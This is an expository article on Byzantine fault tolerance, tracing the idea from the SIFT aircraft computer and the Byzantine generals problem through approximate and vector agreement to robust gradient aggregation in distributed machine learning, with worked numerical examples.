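# From Byzantine Generals to Gradient Aggregation: How a Fault Model Moved from Distributed Computing to Machine Learning

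## Faulty computers and shared training: the background

A Byzantine fault is one in which a component of a computer system may behave in any way, including sending different messages to receivers that should all get the same one. The concept comes from distributed computing, the study of systems in which several computers coordinate on one task by exchanging messages. Researchers at SRI International in California developed it in the 1970s while designing a computer for aircraft. The name comes from a story about treacherous Byzantine generals that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982.

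Machine learning adopted the term much later. Training a large model usually takes many machines, each of which computes part of every update to the model. A machine can return a wrong result because of a hardware defect, a software bug or an intruder, and researchers now call such a machine a Byzantine worker. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), a paper on shortening the workers' messages, cites the 1982 article for the term. The other machines are called honest workers, which means that they follow the protocol, whatever data they hold. Researchers describe most problems in the area using n, the number of participants, and f, the number of faulty ones.

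### Types of fault

According to Gärtner's *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999), designing a fault-tolerant system starts with specifying the faults it should tolerate. Gärtner defines a fault as a defect at the lowest level, such as a memory cell that always returns 0. The defect may put the system into an erroneous state, and a failure occurs when the system then departs from its specification. Many authors use these terms more loosely, writing "Byzantine failure" where others write "Byzantine fault" to mean the same thing.

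The mildest fault in the usual ranking is the crash fault, in which a component stops and sends nothing more. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, points out that a machine can crash while sending a message to several receivers, so that some get the message and others do not, even though the machine sent nothing false. Designers who want an easier problem assume fail-stop behavior. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, defines a fail-stop component as one that, before stopping, enters a state that lets other components detect the failure.

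In an omission fault, some of a component's messages are lost. The component still computes correctly, and in Abraham's definition nothing inside it signals a problem. Decentralized Thoughts (2024), a blog on distributed computing, distinguishes send omissions, which block outgoing messages, from receive omissions, which block incoming ones. It ranks both between the crash fault and the full omission fault. Some rankings add timing faults. *Total Order Broadcast and Multicast Algorithms* (Défago, Schiper and Urbán, 2004) defines a timing fault as a breach of one of the system's assumptions about time, so it cannot occur in a system that makes none.

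Byzantine faults are at the top because they put no limit on behavior. A Byzantine component may alter messages, duplicate them or send ones that nobody requested. It may act together with other faulty components, and it may behave correctly for months before it does any of this. It may also equivocate, which means sending different values to receivers that should get the same one. The cause may be malicious or accidental. For example, a worn circuit produces a Byzantine fault when one receiver reads its output voltage as 0 and another reads it as 1.

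Each type of fault in Abraham's ranking includes the milder ones, since a component that may do anything may also fall silent. A protocol that survives f Byzantine faults therefore also survives f crashes, and if no protocol can survive a certain number of crashes, none can survive that many Byzantine faults. Schneider uses the ranking to argue that life-critical systems should tolerate Byzantine faults, because a design that relies on assumptions about how broken parts behave can fail when they behave otherwise. For most other applications, Schneider considers the fail-stop assumption sufficient.

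### State machine replication

State machine replication protects a service by running the same deterministic program on several machines that agree on the order of inputs. Lamport described the approach in 1978 for systems without faults, and Schneider's tutorial sets out the general form. The program's outputs must depend only on the sequence of requests it processes, not on the time or other activity in the system. Correct copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order then give identical outputs, and a copy that differs from them is faulty. With 2f + 1 copies, the majority output is correct even if f copies are Byzantine, because the other f + 1 agree. For example, if three copies return 7, 7 and 50, the service returns 7. If the faulty copies are fail-stop, f + 1 copies are enough, because any output that appears is correct.

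Voting on outputs is the easier half of the job. The copies must also receive the same requests, and a Byzantine sender can equivocate, so the copies need a protocol for agreeing on what they received. That protocol can require more machines than the vote does. An earlier post on Decentralized Thoughts (2021) collects the limits on f for state machine replication, which depend on how reliably messages arrive on time:

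| Fault type | Messages arrive within a known time limit | The limit holds only from some unknown moment on |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | f < n | f < n/2 |
| Omission | f < n/2 | f < n/2 |
| Byzantine | f < n/2 with cryptographic signatures, f < n/3 without | f < n/3 |

Abraham uses a budget to compare Byzantine faults with crashes. Suppose a protocol running on n machines tolerates f Byzantine faults and k crashes as long as n > 3f + 2k. An adversary then has n − 1 units to spend, and uses three for each Byzantine fault and two for each crash. With seven machines the adversary has six units, so the protocol survives two Byzantine faults or three crashes.

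The requirement that a state machine be deterministic affects any program that takes measurements. One of Schneider's examples is a controller that reads a sensor and adjusts an actuator. If the controller reads the sensor in its own loop, it does not count as a state machine, because its outputs depend on how fast the loop runs, and two healthy copies could read different values. Schneider's solution is to have a separate client read the sensor once and submit the value as a request, so that every copy computes from the same number.

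### Gradient descent split over workers

A machine-learning model has d adjustable numbers, called parameters, and d can run to hundreds of billions. Training searches for parameters that make a loss function small. This function measures the model's errors on the training data. Its gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction of fastest increase, so a small step the opposite way reduces the loss. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it at each step from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate is noisy, but if the sampling is fair it is also unbiased, meaning that estimates over many samples average out to the true gradient.

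Splitting this work over machines takes a parameter server, which holds the model, and n workers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the procedure in rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters x(t) to every worker. Worker i draws a random sample of data, computes an estimate V<sub>i</sub> of the gradient at x(t), and sends it back. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n reported vectors into one, and updates the model:

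x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·F(V<sub>1</sub>, …, V<sub>n</sub>)

Here γ is the step size, a positive number that may change from round to round. The server sends out x(t+1) to begin the next round.

F is usually the plain average because averaging reduces noise. If the workers' errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single estimate, so averaging over a hundred workers cuts the noise to a tenth. But averaging is vulnerable to a faulty worker, because it gives that worker's vector the same weight as any other.

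Blanchard and colleagues make several assumptions about the procedure. The rounds are synchronous, so the server knows when a worker's vector is missing and counts it as 0. The honest workers draw their samples independently from the same data distribution. The Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the other workers propose, and can cooperate. In Abraham's classification, this is close to the strongest kind of adversary, which sees the whole system and waits for the others' messages before choosing its own. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the server is reliable. They note that state machine replication could protect it, so the older method still applies to the server, the one machine whose work is deterministic.

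Other systems have no server, and the workers exchange vectors among themselves. In *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) call these systems "decentralized" and use "distributed" only for systems with a server. They warn that other authors use the two words interchangeably or with their meanings reversed.

The loop with a server remains standard. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), the server still broadcasts the model and aggregates n vectors, but each honest worker sends its momentum, a running combination of its recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient alone. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) keeps the 2017 update equation but relaxes the assumption that all honest workers draw on the same data. Each worker samples from its own dataset, which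 adds another source of difference among honest workers.

### Seven reports, two of them wrong

Take a model with a single parameter and seven workers, so that d = 1, n = 7 and each report is one number. Five workers are honest and report 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. They all received the same parameter and all computed correctly; their answers differ because their samples differ. The mean of the five is 1.02. The other two workers are faulty and both send 50. The plain average of the seven reports is

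(0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 50 + 50) / 7 = 15.01.

The target is 1.02, the average of the honest reports, because nobody in the system knows the true gradient and this average is the best estimate that the honest reports support. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also defines the error of an aggregation rule as the distance between its result and the honest average. The plain average has an error of 13.99. With a step size of 0.1, the server should lower the parameter by about 0.10, but it lowers it by 1.50. If the two faulty workers had sent −50, the average would have been −13.56 and the parameter would have moved the wrong way. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single faulty worker can do this kind of damage to any rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the reports.

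With the same seven workers, milder faults do far less harm. If the two workers crash and the server counts each missing number as 0, the average is 5.1/7, or 0.73, a shorter step in the right direction. If the server divides by the number of reports it received, it gets exactly 1.02, and the only harm is the extra noise from having fewer samples.

Voting does not solve the Byzantine case, because it depends on correct copies matching exactly, and no two of the honest workers match. State machine replication with seven copies requires an output that at least four of them share, and here there is none. A looser rule that accepts the most frequent value would choose 50, the only number that occurs twice, and so do worse than the average.

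Blanchard and colleagues consider making the machines' answers match by having them all agree on a sample of data and compute the same gradient from it, much as Schneider's replicated controllers all receive the same sensor reading. But every machine would then have to receive the data and repeat the whole computation, so seven workers would process no more data per round than one. Blanchard and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of distributing the work. They also consider having the machines agree only on the update to apply. This takes less work, but the machines cannot check whether the chosen update came from a correct computation on real data, and a Byzantine machine may have proposed it.

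The number 50 is easy to suspect, but a report of 1.6 would be harder to judge. It could come from a defective chip, an attacker who has seen the other numbers, or an honest worker with an unusual sample. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the published version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper, lists biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs, network delays and attackers. But under the definition above, a worker that correctly processes biased data is honest, and its report carries information about that data which the trained model may need.

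The older theory assumes that replicated computers should give identical answers, so a difference between two copies is evidence of a fault. In an ordinary training run, honest workers are not meant to match, and their answers differ in every round. Which parts of the older theory still apply to such workers, including its limits on f, its agreement protocols and its definition of a fault?

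## The SIFT aircraft computer and the Byzantine generals, 1978–1982

The study of Byzantine faults grew out of a project on fuel-efficient airliners. In the 1970s NASA was considering aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, which would be safe only if a computer continuously adjusted the controls. Computers on existing jets helped with navigation and flight control, but the crew could take over or do without them if they failed. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the computer that SRI designed for the new aircraft. Its name stands for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. SRI conceived it during a study for NASA in 1972 and 1973, according to *Design Study of Software-Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues, 1982). The Bendix Corporation built the hardware, and SRI's short history of the project,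 *Software implemented fault tolerance*, reports that the system ran for years at NASA's Langley Research Center.

### The reliability target and the vote

Lecture slides from the University of Pisa, *SIFT* (2017), give SIFT's reliability requirement as a failure probability below 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour during a ten-hour flight. Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987), in *Design Verification of SIFT*, give a stricter limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> for the whole flight, or about one failure in a million years of operation. Wensley and colleagues estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, so even the looser limit required the system to be 100,000 times more reliable than a single processor.

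No test can confirm a failure rate that low, so the designers had to prove SIFT's reliability mathematically. This determined what they assumed about faults. Wensley and colleagues refused to let the system fail because of any condition "whose probability cannot be quantified", however implausible it seemed. They had no figures for how often a broken circuit would misbehave in a particular way, so they allowed for any misbehavior, including behavior that "may seem unrealistically malicious".

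SIFT protects its calculations by replicating them. Each processor has its own memory, which the other processors can read but not write to, so a faulty processor can corrupt only its own data. The flight software consists of tasks that repeat at fixed intervals. Several processors, usually three, carry out each repetition independently. A processor that needs the result reads all three copies, uses the value that at least two of them share, and records any disagreement. A program called the global executive, which runs on several processors, uses these records to identify the faulty processor and move its tasks to others.

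The processors do not need to run in lockstep, but their clocks must stay within about 50 microseconds of each other. Free-running clocks would drift further apart than that during a flight. The traditional remedy used three clocks, each of which regularly reset itself to the median of the three readings. If one clock is wrong but gives the same reading to all three, the median is either a good clock's reading or a value between the two good readings.

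The remedy fails if the faulty clock shows different times to different clocks. A weak electrical pulse can cause this when two detectors respond to it at slightly different moments. Suppose good clock A reads 100 and good clock B reads 103, while faulty clock C appears as 98 to A and as 105 to B. A's own reading is the middle of its three (98, 100 and 103), and B's is the middle of its three (100, 103 and 105), so neither clock adjusts. A and B keep drifting apart until the system fails, even though both follow the procedure correctly and only one clock is faulty.

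Wensley and colleagues report that no algorithm for three clocks can rule this out, and they give one for four. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, admit that the SIFT team had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough. The team found the same difficulty in reading sensors and agreeing on diagnostic test results.

### Interactive consistency

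Pease and colleagues stated the common problem in general form. There are n processors, at most f of them faulty, and nobody knows which. Each processor has a private value, such as a clock reading, and can send messages to each of the others. Every nonfaulty processor must work out a list of n values, one per processor, such that

1. all nonfaulty processors compute exactly the same list, and
2. the entry for each nonfaulty processor is that processor's private value.

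They called this interactive consistency. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as all the nonfaulty processors have the same entry, and the procedure need not reveal which processors are faulty. Once the processors share a list, each can apply the same average or filter to it and get the same result.

In a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport describes who contributed what. Lamport had discovered Byzantine faults independently, but people working on SIFT had formulated the problem more simply and elegantly before Lamport joined SRI. Shostak found the solution for four processors and proved the general impossibility result. Pease extended the solution to any number of faults. Lamport contributed the version with signatures and wrote the first draft of the paper, which Shostak disliked enough to rewrite completely.

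Lamport added the story of the generals later. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, he recalls noticing that Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem had received so much attention because it was told as a story. Lamport's generals were at first Albanian, because he thought few Albanians would be in a position to object. Jack Goldberg, a colleague at SRI, advised him to find another name.

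In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The two requirements, which the article calls the interactive consistency conditions, become:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

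This version handles one entry of the list at a time, so the generals run it n times to build the whole list, each acting as commander once.

### Three generals are too few

Suppose there is a commander with two lieutenants, and one of the three, Lieutenant 2, is a traitor. The commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 then has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. Because the commander is loyal, IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

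Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and reports his order truthfully. Lieutenant 1 again has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat, so he must attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, who has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which violates IC1.

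More messages do not help, because a traitor who lies consistently can keep the two situations identical to Lieutenant 1. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust such informal arguments, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. For a rigorous proof, they cite the 1980 article by Pease and colleagues, which shows that the task is impossible even with unlimited rounds of messages.

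A simulation argument extends the result to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then run it, with each playing two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six simulated generals, which the protocol can withstand, so the simulated generals would satisfy IC1 and IC2. Each loyal lieutenant among the three could obey the order chosen by the lieutenants he simulates. The three generals would then cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so the six-general protocol cannot exist.

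The argument works whenever n is at most 3f, because three generals can then divide the n parts so that nobody plays more than f of them. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that the bound is the same if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Four generals are enough

The protocol that reaches the bound is called OM(f), for "oral messages", meaning messages whose sender can put anything in them. With four generals and one traitor, OM(1) has three steps:

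1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order received to the other two.
3. Each lieutenant obeys the majority of the three orders now in hand, or retreats if there is no majority.

If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant. The traitor's message cannot outvote these two, so IC2 holds. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on truthfully what they received. For example, the commander may tell two of them to attack and the third to retreat:

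| Lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| 3 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |

All three attack. They would agree whatever the commander had sent, because after the second step they all have the same three orders.

With more than one traitor, the lieutenants can no longer trust each other's reports in the second step. In OM(f), each lieutenant therefore passes on the order by acting as the commander in a smaller run of the protocol, OM(f − 1), down to OM(0), in which the receivers accept the order they receive. This takes f + 1 rounds. The last round has (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages, or 6 for four generals, 120 for seven and 3,024 for ten. Lamport and colleagues conclude that reliability against arbitrary malfunction seems inherently to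 require many rounds and messages, and that the only way to reduce them is to assume something about how components fail.

### Signed messages

The impossibility proof depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misreport the commander's order. Pease and colleagues also considered the case where a faulty processor can lie about its own value and withhold messages, but cannot alter a message it relays without being detected. They proposed to ensure this with authenticators, extra data that only the originator of a message can produce and that any receiver can check. The 1982 article calls them signatures.

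With signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 cannot forge a signed order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 ignores the false report. If the commander is the traitor and signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other. Both then have the same two orders, know that the commander is the traitor, and reach the same decision by following a rule fixed in advance, such as "retreat if the orders conflict".

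The general protocol, SM(f), works for any number of generals. Each lieutenant who receives a new order adds a signature and sends it to everyone who has not yet signed it. After f + 1 rounds, all loyal lieutenants have the same set of orders. An order that first reaches a lieutenant in the last round carries the signatures of f other lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are traitors, so at least one of those signers was loyal and had already sent the order to all the others. If the commander is loyal, only one validly signed order exists.

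Lamport wrote in a note on the 1980 article that 2f + 1 processors are enough with signatures. Signatures remove the lower limit on the number of processors for agreement itself, but a computer that also votes on its results still needs a majority of its processors to be correct.

Lamport adds that the signatures need to resist only random failure, not an intelligent adversary, and that many designers have misunderstood this. The 1982 article illustrates the difference with a method. Messages are positive integers below P, a power of two, and each processor signs a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P. If P is 16 and the secret number is 5, the signature of message 3 is 15. A receiver checks the signature by multiplying it by 13, which reverses multiplication by 5 because 5 × 13 = 65 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 16. The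 result, 15 × 13 = 195, leaves a remainder of 3, the original message.

With a realistic value of P, such as 2<sup>32</sup>, a broken processor has only about one chance in four billion of producing another processor's signature by accident. An intelligent opponent could easily forge signatures, since anyone who can check them with 13 can work out that the secret number is 5. Lamport and colleagues therefore refer readers to cryptography for protection against malicious opponents. According to Lamport, designers who assume they always need cryptographic signatures reject them as requiring too much computation, and then build systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would be enough.

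### What the proofs assume

The proofs allow faulty processors to do anything, but they make strong assumptions about everything else. OM(f) requires that every message sent arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect the absence of a message. It also requires that every general can message every other directly.

Lamport and colleagues discuss how a real computer could meet these conditions. A failed communication line between two processors has the same effect on OM(f) as the failure of one of the processors, so it counts toward f. Fixed wiring lets a receiver know who sent a message. It also prevents one participant from posing as several, a protection that training runs open to strangers lack. To detect a missing message, a receiver must know the longest time a message can take, and its clock must agree with the sender's to within a known error.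 The SIFT team had needed an agreement procedure partly to synchronize clocks, and Lamport and colleagues write that keeping clocks synchronized despite faults is "as difficult a problem" as that of the generals.

The remaining assumption is the limit f itself. The generals choose a protocol for a given f without measuring how many traitors there are, and its guarantee no longer applies if there are more than f. SIFT's designers could support their limit with component failure rates, provided that processors failed independently. Moser and colleagues call independence an important assumption of the reliability analysis and say that much of SIFT's electronic and mechanical design served to maintain it. Even with independence, two particular processors that each fail once in 10,000 hours have a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of both failing in the same hour, which is ten times the system's hourly failure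 target. SIFT therefore had to take a failed processor out of use quickly, before another could fail.

### Agreement and good decisions

Lamport and colleagues begin with two aims: all loyal generals should decide on the same plan, and a small number of traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Because a bad plan is hard to define precisely, they leave it undefined and instead have the generals agree on what each general's opinion is, then combine those opinions by a robust method.

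The generals choose between attack and retreat by majority vote. A few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and the article argues that neither choice is bad in that case. For ordered values, such as times or temperatures, the median can replace the majority vote, but the argument about evenly divided generals does not transfer easily to numbers. In the example of seven workers, agreement would give every machine the same seven reports, including both 50s. Their median is 1.2, close to the honest average of 1.02. Whether that is close enough depends on what the number is for, which conditions IC1 and IC2 do not address.

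Faulty input devices raise a similar difficulty. A reading comes from a single device, such as a radar, which may send different values to different processors if it is broken. Connecting all the processors to the same wire does not prevent this, since they may still read a weak signal differently. An agreement protocol ensures that they all use the same value, but that value may still be meaningless, so an important measurement needs several sensors. Agreement is still necessary with several sensors, because processors that start from different sets of readings may produce different outputs.

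Even when nothing is broken, processors can get different values from a sensor if they read it while its value is changing. Lamport and colleagues note that using the median in their protocols keeps the result within the range of values the sensor gave.

### From malfunction to attack

The SIFT engineers were concerned with broken hardware, despite the vocabulary of traitors and lies. The 1982 article covers both "random malfunction" and "malicious intelligence", and the distinction matters only for the choice of signature. Such faults also occur without an enemy. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, describes Byzantine failures observed in real systems and states that many misconceptions about them persist. Lamport's note on the 1980 article cites John Morgan, a former Boeing employee who came across the work in 1986. Morgan told Lamport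 in 1997 that, as a result, the people who built Boeing's passenger planes knew about the problem and designed their systems accordingly. He also said that Boeing's military-aircraft and space-station engineers still did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

By the end of the 1990s, researchers were citing attacks as a main reason to tolerate Byzantine faults. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) justify their protocol for replicated internet services by the growing number of malicious attacks and software errors. They assume an adversary that can coordinate the faulty machines and delay messages between correct ones but cannot break the cryptography.

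The proofs of 1980 and 1982 cover this adversary too, as long as it controls at most f machines and the assumptions about messages hold. But component failure rates no longer justify assuming that at most f machines are faulty. An attacker who finds a flaw in one machine can use it on every other machine with the same software, so the number of faulty machines can go from zero to n at once. Castro and Liskov still assume that machines fail independently, but they say that operators must take steps to make this true, and they recommend giving each machine a different implementation of the service, operating system, root password and administrator.

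## Agreement on numbers and vectors, 1983–2013

The agreement protocols of 1980 and 1982 give every honest processor exactly the same list of values. Clocks don't need exact agreement, since a small difference between them does no harm. Levitt, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1983), in *Distributed Avionic Computers*, an SRI report on possible successors to SIFT, write that "approximate agreement" is enough for clocks and that slightly simpler algorithms can provide it.

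SIFT used such an algorithm with four clocks. Each processor reads the other three clocks, replaces any reading too far from its own with its own, and resets its clock to the mean of the four values. In the earlier example, good clocks A and B read 100 and 103, while faulty clock C appears as 98 to A and as 105 to B. If we add a good clock D that reads 101, A resets to 100.5 and B to 102.25. The gap between them falls from 3 to 1.75, whereas it did not shrink under the median of three.

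Levitt and colleagues considered extending this approach from clocks to whole computations. The copies of a program would run at different times on different inputs, so a lightning strike would be less likely to corrupt them all in the same way. Because healthy copies would no longer match, a filter that combines unequal numbers would replace the vote. But the clock rule was too weak a filter, because it draws the copies together slowly and the errors from one faulty copy "can easily overwhelm the control action".

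### Approximate agreement

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, defined the general problem. They presented a first version in October 1983 and published a faster algorithm in 1986. Each of n participants, which they call processes, starts with a real number. For any tolerance ε above zero, however small, a protocol must meet two conditions:

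- **Agreement.** All honest processes eventually halt with outputs within ε of each other.
- **Validity.** The output of each honest process lies within the range of the honest processes' initial values.

The first condition relaxes the exact agreement required in the generals problem. Lamport and colleagues had declined to define a bad plan, but the second condition defines a bad result for numbers as one outside the range of the honest inputs.

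In a synchronous system, where messages arrive within a known time limit, interactive consistency followed by a common averaging function already meets both conditions. Dolev and colleagues wanted something simpler that would also work without the time limit. In each round of their synchronous algorithm, every honest process does the following:

1. It sends its current value to all processes, including itself.
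2. It collects n values, filling in an arbitrary number for any that is missing.
3. It discards the f largest and the f smallest values. From the remaining values in ascending order, it takes the smallest and every f-th one after it, and the average of these becomes its new value.

Discarding the f largest and f smallest values ensures validity. If a value larger than every honest value survived, the f values discarded from the top would be at least as large, so f + 1 values would lie above the honest range. This is impossible because at most f processes are faulty. The same argument applies at the bottom.

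Averaging brings the processes together because their lists are similar. Any two honest processes receive the same values from all the honest senders, so their lists differ in at most f places. Dolev and colleagues proved that each round divides the spread of the honest values by at least

c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If n is at least 3f + 1, then c is at least 2, so the spread at least halves. Extra processes speed this up. With two faults, c is 2 for seven processes and 9 for twenty-one.

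### Seven reports with equivocation

Suppose the seven workers from the earlier example exchange their numbers without a server. The five honest workers hold 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the two faulty ones equivocate, sending 50 to one honest worker and −50 to another. Each worker discards the two largest and two smallest values and, in a simplified version of step 3, averages the rest.

| Honest process | Values from the faulty processes | Values kept | New value |
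|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.20 |
| B | −50, −50 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.83 |

The other three honest processes end up between 0.83 and 1.20, whatever the faulty ones send them. The spread of the honest values has fallen from 0.8 to 0.37, and every new value is inside the original honest range. Further rounds narrow the spread as far as required.

The simplified rule is the trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. The published rule would average only the first and third of the three remaining values, giving 1.2 and 0.8, a spread of 0.4. The trimmed mean does slightly better here, but its guarantee is weaker. If the honest values were 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the same attack would leave A averaging 0.5, 1 and 1 and B averaging 0, 0 and 0.5, so their results would differ by two-thirds of the original spread. Under the published rule,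 their results would be 0.75 and 0.25, which differ by half the original spread.

Dolev and colleagues also proved that no rule can guarantee more if it computes each new value only from the numbers received in that round and always stays within the honest range, whichever f senders are faulty. With seven processes and two faults, such a rule must return 0 for a list of five 0s and two 1s, because both 1s may be false. For the same reason, it must return 1 for a list of one 0 and six 1s. A third list, with three 0s and four 1s, differs from each of these in two places. The rule's result for this third list must be at least 0.5 away from 0 or from 1. Two faulty processes can give one honest process the third list and another honest process either of the other two, by sending 0s to one and 1s to the other.

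A process must also decide when to stop. It knows c, and the values it receives in the first round cover the whole honest range, so it can calculate how many rounds are enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the honest spread of 0.8 requires seven rounds. But process A, which has received 50, calculates thirteen, and a first message of one billion would raise that to 37. Dolev and colleagues acknowledge that faulty processes can make the run arbitrarily long in this way. The algorithm does tolerate any f faults at a time, not just f in total. A repaired process can rejoin the synchronous version in any round by sending an arbitrary value.

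Clock synchronization was an early practical use. Lundelius and Lynch's *A New Fault-tolerant Algorithm for Clock Synchronization* (1984) drew on the 1983 work to keep clocks within a small constant of each other as long as fewer than a third of the processes are faulty. Lamport and Melliar-Smith's *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* gives two algorithms with a similar limit and another that uses digital signatures to work as long as fewer than half are faulty.

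Clocks mainly need to stay close to each other, whereas a training run needs a good estimate of the gradient. If the two faulty workers send 50 to everyone, all five honest processes compute 1.2 in the first round, which meets both conditions but is not the honest average of 1.02. In their survey *SoK: Approximate Agreement*, Ghinea and Liu-Zhang point out that validity still allows an adversary to bias the result toward either end of the honest range. With a single reliable parameter server, only one machine computes the update, so agreement is not an issue and the remaining question is how close the result is to the honest average.

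### Messages without a time limit

In an asynchronous system, messages may take any length of time, so a process cannot distinguish a slow sender from a crashed one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement in such a system if even one process may crash. Randomized protocols can reach exact agreement with probability 1, but not within any fixed number of steps. Dolev and colleagues showed that approximate agreement avoids the impossibility result, because a deterministic protocol that always halts can bring the correct processes' values arbitrarily close together, even when the faults are Byzantine rather than crashes.

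The asynchronous algorithm has the same structure, but each process continues as soon as it has n − f values, because the other f may never arrive. Two honest processes' lists may therefore differ in 2f places, with f differences due to equivocating senders and f due to honest senders that one process heard in time and the other did not. To account for this, the rule averages every 2f-th survivor instead of every f-th. Discarding 2f of the n − f values leaves n − 3f survivors, and selecting two of them requires at least 2f + 1. Thus n must be at least 5f + 1, which means eleven processes for two faults instead of seven.

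In 2004 Abraham, Amit and Dolev reduced the requirement to 3f + 1 processes. As Ghinea and Liu-Zhang explain, their protocol sends values through a broadcast that prevents equivocation. Each process also waits until it has all the values that n − f other processes report having received, so any two honest processes share enough values. No asynchronous protocol works with fewer than 3f + 1 processes, even with signatures.

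### From numbers to vectors

Trimming can be extended to a gradient with d entries by trimming each entry separately. This keeps every entry within the range of the honest values, but the resulting vector may not be a weighted average of the honest vectors. Mendes and Herlihy studied this problem in 2013, as did Vaidya and Garg, independently, in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*.

Vaidya and Garg give an example with four processes, one of them faulty. The honest processes hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If the faulty process sends (0, 0, 0), trimming the largest and smallest values of each entry gives (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the range of the honest values, but the three add up to 1/2, so the result is not a probability vector.

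The damage can be more serious when the vectors are gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters, three honest workers report (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (0.5, 0.5), and a faulty worker reports (−10, −10). In each entry, the server drops the lowest and highest values, −10 and 3, and averages −1 and 0.5, which gives (−0.25, −0.25). The server moves the parameters against this gradient, so it raises both by the same amount. But the entries of each honest gradient have a positive sum, so according to every honest worker, raising both parameters by the same small amount would increase the error.

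Both pairs of researchers therefore required the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For single numbers, the hull is the range, so this requirement extends the validity condition of Dolev and colleagues. For three points that are not on one line, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners. In the example, every point in the hull of the honest vectors has entries with a positive sum, so this requirement rules out the harmful update.

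### The safe area

An honest process cannot identify the false vectors, so it looks for a point that lies in the convex hull of the honest vectors whichever f are false. It forms the convex hull of every group of n − f vectors and finds the region common to all the hulls, which Mendes and Herlihy call the safe area. At least one group contains only honest vectors, so the safe area lies inside the honest hull.

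For single numbers, the safe area is the interval that remains after trimming. If the seven reports include two 50s, the ranges of all groups of five reports overlap from 1.0 to 1.4, the smallest and largest values that process A kept. In the two-parameter example, the safe area is the single point (0.5, 0.5). An update based on this point lowers both parameters and reduces the error according to all three honest workers.

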